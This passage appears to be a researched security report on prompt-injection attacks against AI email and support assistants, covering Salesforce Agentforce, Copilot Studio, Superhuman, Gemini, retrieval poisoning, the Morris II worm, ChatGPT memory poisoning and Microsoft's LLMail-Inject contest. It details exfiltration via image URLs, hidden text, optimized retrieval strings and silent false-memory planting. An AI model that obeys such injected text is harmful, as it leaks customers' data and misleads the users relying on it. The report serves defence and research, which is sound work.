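Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection, according to CSO Online, but called the route by which data left "configuration-specific". Companies could already require an employee to confirm an agent's actions, and one that had done so for email would have had a chance to stop the theft. Capsule objected to relying on manual approval. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," Paz told VentureBeat. Capsule instead blamed the default setting, which it considered insecure because companies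 were exposed unless they changed it.

Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that after the article appeared a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for confirmation by default before email actions. This is second-hand, and Claw Times is not a careful source, because it also claims that Microsoft's patch for a related flaw failed, which VentureBeat's text does not support. Security Boulevard does report that Salesforce patched PipeLeak, but its description of the flaw does not mention the default setting.

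If the report is accurate, Salesforce accepted Capsule's complaint about the default but kept its own remedy. Paz's objection is also weaker against the new setting than against the one he described, because an agent that must ask before it sends email can still read, sort and summarise leads without anyone approving "every single operation". VentureBeat itself recommended confirmation for outgoing messages as an interim measure. The objection is stronger for a support desk, where sending email is most of the job. If an employee must confirm each email there, the assistant is no longer autonomous and only writes drafts, and the protection depends on whether the employee notices anything wrong in the message.

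ServiceNow, which sells software for handling support tickets, defended its product more firmly in a similar case. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test by Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni, who put a hostile instruction in a ticket. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents, one that could read CRM records and one that could send email. ServiceNow told him the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but left cooperation between agents on by default. Costello thought only human approval would fix the problem, but conceded that this would undercut the automation, as Paz had argued. At a minimum, he wanted companies to have to switch the feature on themselves.

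These arguments matter because many companies never change a default. When a vendor calls a weakness a configuration issue, each customer has to find the setting on its own, and the employee who sets up an enquiry form may not know that the form can affect an agent's email tool.

### ShareLeak: the same attack through a Microsoft form

Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, is the SharePoint form attack on Copilot Studio mentioned earlier, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-21520. An attacker typed text into a comment field that imitated a message from the system's operator. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions, and the agent looked up customer data in SharePoint and emailed it out through Outlook. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but the data still got out, and that the software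 meant to prevent such leaks was not triggered because Outlook was an approved route. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. Help Net Security repeats Capsule's description of the flaw as critical, but Microsoft rated it 7.5, which CVSS classes as high. *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an entry by Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, records that the attack required no action by a user. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online explains what Microsoft changed, and an outsider can't tell whether the patch separated comments from instructions, restricted the email or merely blocked text like Capsule's.

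### Closing exits and limiting what the agent can read

Willison argues that the outbound channel is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. The Agentforce cases show that removing it can still take a lot of work, since each fix dealt only with the route that researchers had reported. An agent that displays no images or links and has no email tool would have given all three attacks far fewer ways to send data out, but Salesforce's customers buy agents partly to contact leads.

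The published descriptions of Salesforce's fixes don't mention how much the agent may read, which is also part of the problem. In each attack on Agentforce, a form entry from one stranger led the agent to fetch records about other people. Program code could have confined the search to the lead that the employee had opened, just as it fetched only Nora's record at the lamp shop.

Such a limit is harder to set when the employee's question covers many records. A sales manager who asks which of the month's leads look most promising needs the agent to read them all, and one may contain an attacker's text. The software could then let the agent read every lead but withhold the email tool until the task is over. VentureBeat advised companies to check how much CRM data each agent can reach. That leaves the work to Salesforce's customers, much as the confirmation setting did before Salesforce reportedly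 changed it.

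## Assistants that send nothing themselves: hidden text, false summaries and altered drafts

An assistant without an email tool could not have carried out PipeLeak, in which the agent mailed lead records to the attacker. But an assistant that only reads messages and writes drafts still poses risks, even if an employee sees every reply before a customer does. Software can transmit data while the assistant is preparing its answer, the answer can mislead the employee who asked for it, and an employee may approve a draft that contains an attacker's words.

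### Superhuman: a summary that leaked other emails

Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant that searches the user's mailbox and answers questions about it. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a January 2026 report by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how one message in the inbox could make the assistant disclose the others. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant retrieved the past hour's emails, including one from the attacker that the user had never opened.

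The attacker wrote that the user must be able to rate the search results on a form, and gave the address of a Google Form that the attacker owned. A Google Form's web address can include answers, so that opening the address submits them. The attacker told the assistant to add the retrieved emails to the address and present it as an image. As in ForcedLeak, the browser automatically tried to fetch the image, which submitted the form and let the attacker read the emails among the responses.

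Superhuman, like Salesforce, had a content security policy, but its list of permitted domains included docs.google.com, where Google hosts its forms. Willison identifies that entry as the root cause in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a short comment on the report. ForcedLeak had depended on a domain whose registration had lapsed, whereas Google still owned and operated docs.google.com. However, anyone with a Google account can create a form there, so the policy also permitted forms made by strangers.

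PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test, without the user doing anything more than asking for the summary.

The firm found a second route that did not depend on the list. Superhuman's assistant could open web pages to answer questions, such as those about the news. It could open any address, so an injected instruction could make it open one on the attacker's server with text from the mailbox added to the address. A page's address can carry customer data out just as an image's can, although a company reviewing its assistant's tools would probably classify web access as reading.

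A related product, Superhuman Go, failed at a task similar to customer support. A user looking at a page of online reviews asked whether anything in their email would help them respond to the negative ones. The page contained a prompt injection, and the assistant put revenue and cost figures from an email into the address of a one-pixel-wide image.

PromptArmor reported the first flaws on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. By its account, Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and began releasing patches on Tuesday. PromptArmor reported more problems on 5 January, and Superhuman patched those on 11 January, the day before publication. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the matter as urgent. Neither account mentions anyone other than the researchers exploiting the flaws.

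### Manus: code that ran before the warning

In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported on a flaw in Manus, an AI agent that users can connect to Gmail and other services. Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with hidden instructions, which Manus flagged to the user as malicious. From its response, the researchers concluded that the agent had started to follow the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it.

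They then disguised some harmless code so that the agent would not recognise it at once. While working out what the email contained, Manus decoded the code and ran it on a server, then warned the user.

Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. The test code did no damage, and TechRadar does not describe what data other code could have reached. But a company may let its support assistant run code to open attachments or add up a customer's spreadsheet. The assistant could then run an attacker's code while processing an email, and an employee who reviews the draft afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

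### A false warning in Gemini's summary

A summary can also harm its reader without revealing any data. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack on Gmail's Gemini assistant that a researcher submitted to 0din, a platform that rewards people for finding flaws in AI products. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email with an instruction hidden in white, zero-size type. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini summarises the visible text and adds a false warning that someone has compromised the recipient's Gmail password. The warning includes a phone number, and if the recipient calls it, the attacker can ask for the real password.

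The email needs no link or attachment, so it contains little that a spam filter would flag. Figueroa attributes the attack's success partly to a tag around the hidden text that made it look like an administrator's instruction. He reports no test without the tag, but his explanation fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who wrote a text partly from its style.

Google told IT Brew's *In summary* that it was constantly strengthening its defences. Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive showed the outlet that the attack still worked on 15 July 2025, five days after publication. In his test, Gemini repeated the attacker's message, but its summary began with a note that the email had a hidden warning in its signature, which gave the reader a reason to doubt the message.

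### How text can be invisible to the employee and legible to the model

The model can receive words that the employee's mail program doesn't show, like the sentence in white type at the lamp shop. This can happen whether the software that prepares the prompt strips out the formatting or passes the whole email to the model as raw code.

Setting text to size zero or positioning it outside the visible area has the same effect as making it white. Browsers also don't display HTML comments, which programmers use to leave notes for each other. A sender can put zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, inside a word to stop a filter from finding it. Many models can also decode text in Base64.

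Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that whether such text reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts the email. A converter that keeps only the text of a page would normally drop an HTML comment and keep the white sentence, whereas raw HTML contains both. According to ReversingLabs, Forcepoint X-Labs tested an email summariser that had no protective measures and found that hidden HTML changed the summary without any sign to the reader. The test confirms the mechanism, but commercial products usually have some defences.

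Figueroa and Barracuda both recommend using program code to strip out hidden text before the model runs. Apollo Raines, who develops a code-review service, told Arntz that every vendor should do this but that attackers would keep finding new ways to encode their text.

Attackers don't always need to hide their instructions. The Superhuman attack used white text on a white background, but PromptArmor notes that visible text would have worked just as well, because the user never opened the email. Dennis Xu, an analyst at Gartner, asked IT Brew what would happen if someone put a visible command in a 20-page email, or made the type grey. Stripping hidden text forces attackers to put their instructions where an employee could read them, which helps only if the employee reads the original message as well as the summary.

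### Three ways to summarise an email with Copilot

Products from the same company can respond differently to the same email. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, a March 2026 report from the security firm Permiso, compares the "Summarize" button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane in Outlook, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings.

Copilot flagged a short email with an obvious injected instruction and refused to summarize it. After the researchers added more ordinary business text, the summary button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the injected text in its output. The chat pane usually ignored or refused the instruction, but followed it in some mail programs. Teams was the most likely to produce a normal summary with the attacker's text at the end.

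Permiso gives no counts, so success rates can't be calculated from its results. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, also stresses that the attack does not succeed every time. But an attacker may not need the attack to work in all three programs, because an employee who gets a refusal in Outlook can ask again in Teams.

The researchers used the method to add to the summary a security alert containing a link. They also found that Copilot could look up recent Teams messages and put their content into the attacker's link. If the alert misled an employee into clicking the link, the click would send that content to the attacker's server as part of the web address, even though the assistant itself had sent nothing. Permiso does not claim that the attack would always steal data, because that depends on what Copilot can retrieve and whether other security software checks the link.

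According to Permiso, Microsoft reproduced the behaviour five days after the report of 23 January and finished its fixes on 11 March. The flaw entered the public catalogue the next day as CVE-2026-26133. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) relays Microsoft's severity rating and records a score of 7.1, an official fix and no known exploitation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links the same CVE number to manipulated summaries and to Andi Ahmeti, the researcher Permiso names as the finder.

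The score reflects the leak more than the false alert, because it rates the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity, meaning the alteration of information, as low. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42893* (2026), an entry from May, describes a Copilot flaw in Outlook for iOS that let an attacker without an account alter information, though it disclosed none. No user had to do anything for the attack to work. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-55145* (2026), from July, lists another tampering flaw in Outlook's Copilot. Microsoft fixed both, but the entries don't explain how the attacks worked.

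Both Figueroa and Permiso argue that people trust a summary more than the email it came from. This is plausible, because employees learn to distrust strangers' emails but the summary appears in their own software. Neither report tested the claim on employees. The obvious remedy is to teach staff to doubt the assistant's output, but Mynavi News points out that the company would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

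Figueroa suggests having software scan summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Customers have good reasons to include phone numbers and links in their emails to a support desk, so flagging them all would soon annoy the staff. The lamp shop could instead flag only numbers and links that are not on its own list, and show which email each came from.

### The right recipient and the wrong words

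Attacks on summaries target the employee, but an attacker can also use the assistant to change what the company tells other people. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) measured how easily text in business software changes what an agent writes and to whom. Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne Technologies, and their paper also presents a filter they developed.

The benchmark has 215 scenarios in simulated versions of 24 services, including Gmail, Salesforce and the support platforms Zendesk and Intercom. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a harmless task, such as sorting an inbox. A language model acting as the attacker writes a text, and the test software puts it where the agent will read it, for example in an email or a CRM note. When the agent finishes, a model acting as judge decides whether the attack worked fully, partly or not at all. The attacker has up to five attempts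 and sees the judge's comments after each failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the attacker and the judge. GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the attempts again, and in 92% of them it agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on whether harm had occurred.

These attacks exploit details the user didn't specify, rather than ordering the agent to ignore its instructions. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email a summary to the owner of a customer account. According to a note in the Salesforce record, such summaries now go to a different address, and the agent uses it.

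In another example, the agent's task is to answer urgent emails. The attacker's email asks for a confirmation that includes a certain reference code. The agent replies to the correct person, but the reply contains some of the attacker's wording. The same method can insert a link or a signature.

The agent can also pass on a link without writing to anyone outside. One user asks the agent to summarize the week's calendar and forbids it to change events or send email. An event description contains a link to supposed reading material. The agent can obey both restrictions and still repeat the link in its summary, where the user may click it.

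Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the eight models, at 32%. The three GPT-5.4 models had rates between 64% and 73%, the three Gemini models between 79% and 81%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 just under 80%. These rates count partial successes. They are also higher than a random set of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios that had worked on Haiku at least once during development (648 of 1,731 candidates). That selection probably inflates Haiku's rate relative to the others. On Intercom, attacks succeeded against six of the models in one to three of the eight scenarios each, but eight scenarios are too few for a reliable rate.

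The paper breaks down the kinds of attack for Haiku only, using 96 of the scenarios.

| What the attack changes | Scenarios | Success with one attempt | Success with up to three revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the agent's answer to its user | 40 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| The content of a message to the correct recipient | 34 | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| The recipient | 22 | 22.7% | 45.5% |

Because there were so few scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for a changed recipient after three attempts is wide, from 27% to 68%. The interval for a relayed link is 80% to 98%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, at least for this model.

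The attacker found it hardest to change the recipient, which is also the easiest change to prevent. Dingeto and Leeney recommend fixing the reply address to the original sender's. Ordinary program code can do this, but it doesn't protect the text of the message, where the attacks succeeded more often.

In the benchmark, agents sent their messages themselves. A draft-only assistant could write the same text, but an employee could correct it before sending if they noticed the changes.

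At the lamp shop, an attacker who wrote the original email would receive a statement from the company in words he had chosen, and he could show it to others as genuine. An innocent customer can also receive an attacker's words if the assistant reads something a third person wrote. Suppose a thief poses as the carrier and tells the shop that customers must release delayed parcels through a certain web page. If the assistant uses that message when it answers Nora, the reply she receives may contain the thief's link. The reply would come from the shop's real address and mention her real order.

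Clear limits in the user's request stopped some attacks. When a user told the agent to update only the description of a record, injected requests to change other fields succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases across all eight models. A support desk can use such limits for actions because it can name the actions in advance, but it can't list every false sentence that a reply should leave out.

StackOne's filter examines text before the agent reads it. In scenarios where attacks had already succeeded, it cut the success rate on three models from 86–88% to about 11%. But the test reused the same attack texts, so it does not show how well attacks rewritten to get past the filter would work.

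### Phishing emails written for two readers

In July 2025, Google's spokesperson and Xu told IT Brew that they had not yet seen real attacks like the one on Gemini. Later that month, Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The company's October 2026 account gives more detail and is better evidence that criminals have tried the method.

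The email that Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, which mail filters have trouble inspecting, and gave the reader the password in the message. Opening the file would have led to stolen credentials or malicious software. The email also contained hidden instructions telling the AI assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent. A recipient who had ignored the message might then return to it because of the assistant's summary.

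Barracuda also described an invoice email in which hidden text told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task in its summary. An employee who made the change would send the next payment to the attacker. Another example used a fake maintenance request to try to make a customer-service bot reveal its configuration.

These examples show that someone sent such emails, but not how many were sent. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Arntz reports how often an assistant followed the instructions or whether anyone lost money. Barracuda sells email security, so it benefits if companies take the threat seriously.

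Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports a much larger figure from the same company, more than a million phishing emails with hidden text. The senders of these emails had hidden large amounts of harmless text to confuse security filters. A support desk that searches its mail for invisible text will therefore find a lot that was never meant to instruct an assistant.

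### What removing the send tool prevents

Removing the email tool stops an agent from mailing out records by itself, as Zenity's replica and the agent in PipeLeak did. An employee must click to send each reply, so an attacker cannot take an attack that works on one draft in ten and repeat it overnight across thousands of conversations.

It also gives the help desk more control over who receives the reply, because its software can fill in the address without the model ever handling that field. An employee can still forward the message elsewhere, but hostile text in an email can't change the address.

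The other outbound channels need their own controls, because the attack on Superhuman's summaries used the browser and the attack on its web search used a tool for reading pages. The lamp shop would have to display drafts and summaries without loading outside images, and deny the assistant open access to the web. If the assistant must run code, the code has to run in an environment with no connection to customer records or the internet. Dingeto and Leeney also recommend showing links as plain addresses, so that harmless-looking text can't hide where they lead.

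Even with those measures, the sentence added to Nora's email could put another customer's address into the draft if the lookup tool allowed it. The address would leave the shop only if the employee, with the draft on the screen, clicked send.

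## Old tickets and stored memory as carriers of hostile instructions

An employee who doubts a draft and compares it with the email it answers will not find hostile text that came weeks earlier in another customer's message. The assistant may have found that text while looking for an example to follow. The form entries in ForcedLeak and PipeLeak also sat in a database for a time, but an employee then asked about those entries. Search software selects the text from old tickets, and the employee may not know that it exists.

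### Why assistants reuse old tickets

Solved tickets answer questions that customers have asked, including some that the company didn't anticipate in its help articles, and the answers are in wording that staff have already used. Suppose Nora wants to know whether her lamp fits an unusually thick handlebar. The lamp shop has no article about handlebars, but an employee answered the same question in March, and an assistant that finds the exchange can reuse the answer. Zendesk's product searches solved tickets in this situation.

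To search by meaning, the software first runs every ticket through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers of fixed length. It does the same with Nora's email and then compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two lists. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their magnitudes, so the result always lies between −1 and 1. Texts on the same subject tend to score high even if they share few words. The software copies the highest-scoring tickets, often five, into the prompt.

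The score reflects only what a text is about, regardless of who wrote it. Suppose the person who asked about handlebars in March added a sentence in white type telling the assistant to send customers to a web page for fitting instructions. The employee answered the visible question and closed the ticket. In June that ticket scores high for Nora's email, and the sentence in white type enters the prompt for the reply to her.

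*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) studied a similar problem. Its agents keep records of past tasks to use as examples for later ones, and an ordinary user can plant a bad record just by sending queries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attacks impractical because an outsider would need the victim's login to reach the agent. That objection is weak for a support desk, which invites strangers to write to its assistant.

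### Getting a planted message into the search results

A planted message has no effect until a search returns it. Many earlier experiments skipped this step, for example by making the hostile email the latest one and having the user ask about the latest email. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searches would return planted messages, using 11 public search collections that included financial questions and scientific abstracts. Plain hostile instructions never reached the top five results, because genuine documents always matched the question more closely.

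The researchers therefore divided the planted text into the hostile instructions and a short string of tokens that only has to raise the similarity score. Their program generates thousands of random strings and uses the embedding model to score each one with the instructions attached. It keeps the highest-scoring fifth, makes their tokens more likely in the next batch, and repeats this 30 times. The attacker needs only the ordinary access to the embedding model that its provider sells. Preparing a string for one expected question cost $0.21 with OpenAI's model.

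With strings of five to ten tokens, a single planted text reached the top five for nearly every question in seven of the collections. The attack was harder when a collection held more good answers to the question, but the total number of documents made no visible difference. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A help desk with hundreds of solved tickets about late parcels would be harder to attack on that subject than on handlebars, although an attack on handlebars would affect replies to fewer customers.

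For the email experiments, Chang and colleagues used the mailbox of one employee of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. A language model wrote ten questions that this user might often ask, such as how an approval process works. For each question, the researchers planted one hostile email and had an agent search the mailbox and answer. The agent could also send email, look up contacts and run code. They ran each test five times. The table gives the results for the variant that put both the optimised string and the user's question before the instructions.

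| What the planted email made the agent do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer chosen by the attacker | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the attacker's instructions into that email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same code, in a system of several agents | 80% | 36% |

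The 80% highlighted in the paper's summary applies only to the multi-agent system. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because the agent had received the code from another agent and had never seen the email. The phishing results matter more for a support desk, where sending email is the assistant's normal work. Both models date from 2024, so the table is poor evidence of how often a current model would follow the hostile instructions. The findings about search should stay relevant longer because they don't depend on the model that writes the reply.

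An attacker may not need the optimised string. In a simpler test, the researchers put a copy of the user's question before the instructions. With GPT-4o, the planted email then reached the top five every time in three of the four single-agent tasks and 56% of the time in the fourth. An attacker could do much the same by hand by sending the lamp shop a genuine-looking question about handlebars.

Chang and colleagues tested only similarity search. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* also matches words and re-sorts the results, which could push a string of odd tokens down the list. These steps would probably do less against a well-written question with a hostile sentence at the end. How well the optimised strings work depends on the embedding model. Those made for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, although those made for OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average across the models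 tested. Rewording the user's question before the search barely helped, and an attacker who prepared for several wordings removed that small benefit.

### Morris II: emails that copy themselves

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described Morris II, an attack that spread through assistants' stored mail. It was named after the Morris worm of 1988, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. The hostile email told the assistant to copy the email's instructions into its output and add private information from other messages. The assistant stored the email automatically and later retrieved it while writing to someone else. If the recipient had a similar assistant, that assistant stored the copy and the process repeated.

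According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the Morris II researchers tested this on an assistant they had built, using 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. About one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. That figure may depend heavily on the set-up. Morris II relied on a bland company description at the top of the email to get it retrieved, which almost never worked in tests by Chang and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also stresses that Morris II showed the attack was feasible, but that nobody had observed it spreading on public email systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) has since extended the method to widely used agent frameworks, where the instructions spread through files that the agents save and reload.

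Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that blocks output too similar to the input. It caught every worm in their test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. But it detects only copying, so it would miss an old ticket that only tells the assistant to add a link to Nora's reply.

### Email that becomes lasting memory

An old ticket affects a draft only if the search returns it. Some assistants also keep notes, such as a user's preferences, that the software loads into every prompt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents, distinguishes persistence that depends on retrieval from persistence that doesn't. Hostile instructions in these notes are more dangerous because they can affect every later task.

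Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether one email could plant a false memory in a personal assistant. They set up a real mail server with an inbox containing harmless messages and one hostile email. The assistant then processed the inbox, either at the user's request or on a schedule in the background. In a new session, with the email no longer in the prompt, the researchers asked a question relevant to the false memory. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant stored the memory, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it.

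The attacker in this test gets one attempt and no feedback, so Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write the emails by practicing on a simplified copy of such an assistant. They used 52 of their 108 cases for training and 56 for the final test.

| Assistant and model | Working in the background | Answering the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
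| An assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Five kinds of handwritten attack, including a plain request to save the memory silently, failed completely on these two models. Success depended on the trained attacker, which a casual attacker would not have. The choice of cases also favoured success, because the researchers began with 200 false memories, inserted each directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour.

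Telling the assistant to report what it had checked and done made most of the attacks visible. The rate of completely successful attacks fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so someone would have had to read the report and delete the entry.

Zhang and colleagues argue that authenticating the sender would not solve the problem. Mail servers can check whether a domain authorised a message, but not whether an assistant should remember its content. An attacker can pass the check from his own domain or a hijacked account, and an honest colleague can forward a hostile message. Likewise, verifying that an email came from Nora's real address would do little to confirm her claim that the shop always refunds her without a return.

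The preprint is unfinished. A sentence on limitations ends in a placeholder, and the conclusion mentions defences, such as memory filters, that do not appear in the experiments section. Another group needs to confirm the central results.

### ZombieAgent: a stored rule in ChatGPT

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a similar attack on a commercial product. ChatGPT can connect to services such as Gmail and can store memories about its user. OpenAI had tried to separate these features by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service. Instructions in an email therefore could not directly make ChatGPT save a memory.

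Radware, a security company, found that sharing a file containing hidden instructions could make ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. The first told it to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The second told it to save any sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI's restriction did not prevent this, because ChatGPT could still read its memory first and open Gmail afterwards. The attacker could then change the instructions by sending a new email.

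Radware says it reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, that the company running OpenAI's bug reporting reproduced them four days later, and that OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* gives the same date for the fix and notes that Radware did not explain it. Radware was promoting a product for protecting AI agents on the same page. A support desk should still take the file route seriously, since customers routinely attach files.

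### How far this applies to a ticket system

None of these experiments used a help desk, which in some respects would be easier to attack. A personal assistant saves only some of what it reads, and Zhang and colleagues needed a trained model to make it save something. A ticket system stores every message in the sender's own words. A ticket can also affect many customers. Zhang and colleagues tested false memories that affected one user, and did not test whether one customer's text could contaminate another's memory.

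In other respects the attacker's task is harder. The stored ticket has to outrank genuine ones, and it stops having an effect as soon as Nora asks about something else. The assistant may also have fewer tools than the agents in the Enron tests, and an employee may review its drafts. The high success rates for always-loaded memory apply to a support assistant only if it keeps that kind of memory, such as a summary of each customer that it updates after every conversation. For an assistant that only searches solved tickets, Chang and colleagues' retrieval results are a better guide to the risk.

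### Rules for what the assistant may store and reuse

The lamp shop could keep a separate store for each customer. Program code would select Nora's own tickets before the similarity search began, so neither a stranger's ticket nor his address could enter her prompt. *MemPoison* (2026) points out that strict separation does not prevent poisoning through incoming emails. Someone who forges Nora's address can add text to her history. Authentication helps here because it determines whose store a message goes into. But with separate stores, the assistant can no longer find the useful answer from March.

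Articles approved by staff can make that answer available again. An employee writes a short article about handlebars from the visible exchange, which leaves out the white sentence, and the assistant uses the article as a model instead of the ticket. If the assistant drafts the article from the full ticket, the white sentence can influence it, and approval would then give the article more authority. Searching only the staff's past replies takes less work, but the software must remove the customer messages quoted below them, and any reply that the assistant drafted from a hostile ticket may already contain the attacker's link.

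Expiry dates limit how long a planted message can work. The shop might drop tickets from the search after six months and delete notes about an order once the return period ends. But deleting the original may not be enough. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one hostile text in each of 155 task sequences and found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible. They distinguish persistence, in which the original entry stays in memory, from propagation, in which the agent acts on the entry and the software saves the result as a new one. The new entry would normally get a new date, so the software should give it the expiry date of the message it came from.

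Each stored item needs a record of its origin: the message it came from, the sender, the date and any later items the assistant wrote while that item was in its prompt. When an employee discovers a hostile ticket, the shop can use the record to find and delete everything derived from it. The software can also use the record to keep outsiders' text out of notes that are loaded into every prompt. Program code has to enforce this restriction, because the model might ignore a label in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also recommend recording origins and asking users to confirm sensitive memory changes, but they tested neither measure.

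*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memory more aggressively were easier to exploit. A small shop could reasonably give its assistant no lasting memory, because the CRM already holds Nora's address and orders, and program code can fetch them for each email.

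## The LLMail-Inject competition and the limits of filters

A shop's assistant can work without lasting memory, but it still has to read incoming email. Many vendors screen this text for hostile instructions or mark it as untrusted, because a company can adopt either measure without changing its inbox or tools. Microsoft appears to have used a filter to fix Copilot Studio in April 2025. The previous winter, it had tested several such defences by inviting the public to attack an email assistant.

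### A public contest to misuse an email assistant

LLMail-Inject ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It was one of four official competitions at an academic conference on secure machine learning, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025).

Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes a competition in which each entrant played an attacker who could act only by emailing a user of a simulated mail service. The user then asked the assistant for something, such as a summary of the latest emails about a project, and the software fetched relevant messages from the mailbox. The entrant's email had to make the assistant use its mail tool to send a particular message that the user had not asked for.

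In some scenarios, the software always put the hostile email in the prompt. In others, a search had to select it first, so the entrant also had to write an email that matched the user's question, as Chang and colleagues did in the Enron mailbox. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both small models from 2024.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the competition's results, reports 461,640 submissions from 839 participants, an average of about 550 each. Participants could revise a failed email and try again, as a real attacker would.

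A submission could fail at several stages. The search might not select the email, or a defence might detect it. The assistant might read it without calling the mail tool, or call the tool with the wrong address or text. The chance of complete success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(undetected) × P(tool called) × P(correct arguments)

Each factor is the share of emails that pass a stage, out of those that reached it. Suppose the four shares are 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%. The product is 1%, so a vendor could advertise that 99% of attacks fail, even though the filter stopped only 80% of the emails that reached it. The other attacks failed at the search or the model.

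A support desk loses some of that protection. Its software always gives the model the email it is answering, so the attacker doesn't need a search to retrieve it. The reply goes to the sender automatically, so the attacker doesn't have to get an address right, and any reply that contains the data may be enough. If the first and last factors rise to 100%, 4% of attacks succeed against the same filter and model.

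The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do, because it includes beginners' failed experiments. A company has more reason to worry about whether one person eventually finds an email that works, because that person can send it again.

### Four ways to defend the assistant

The contest tested four defences, separately and all together.

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, and the standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything marked. A program can mark an email by putting it between unusual delimiters, inserting a special character between its words or encoding the whole text. At the lamp shop, the marks would cover all of Nora's email, including the added sentence about another customer's address. Spotlighting is easy to add and needs no training. But the marks and the instruction to respect them are more tokens in the prompt,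 so they have the same weakness as role tags.

The second defence was Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier. It is quick, but it detects attacks only by their resemblance to its training examples.

The third defence uses a general language model as a judge. A program gives it the email and asks whether the text tries to instruct an assistant. A judge can recognise phrasings and languages that are missing from a classifier's training examples. But it also has to process the hostile text, so an attacker can include a passage written to mislead it.

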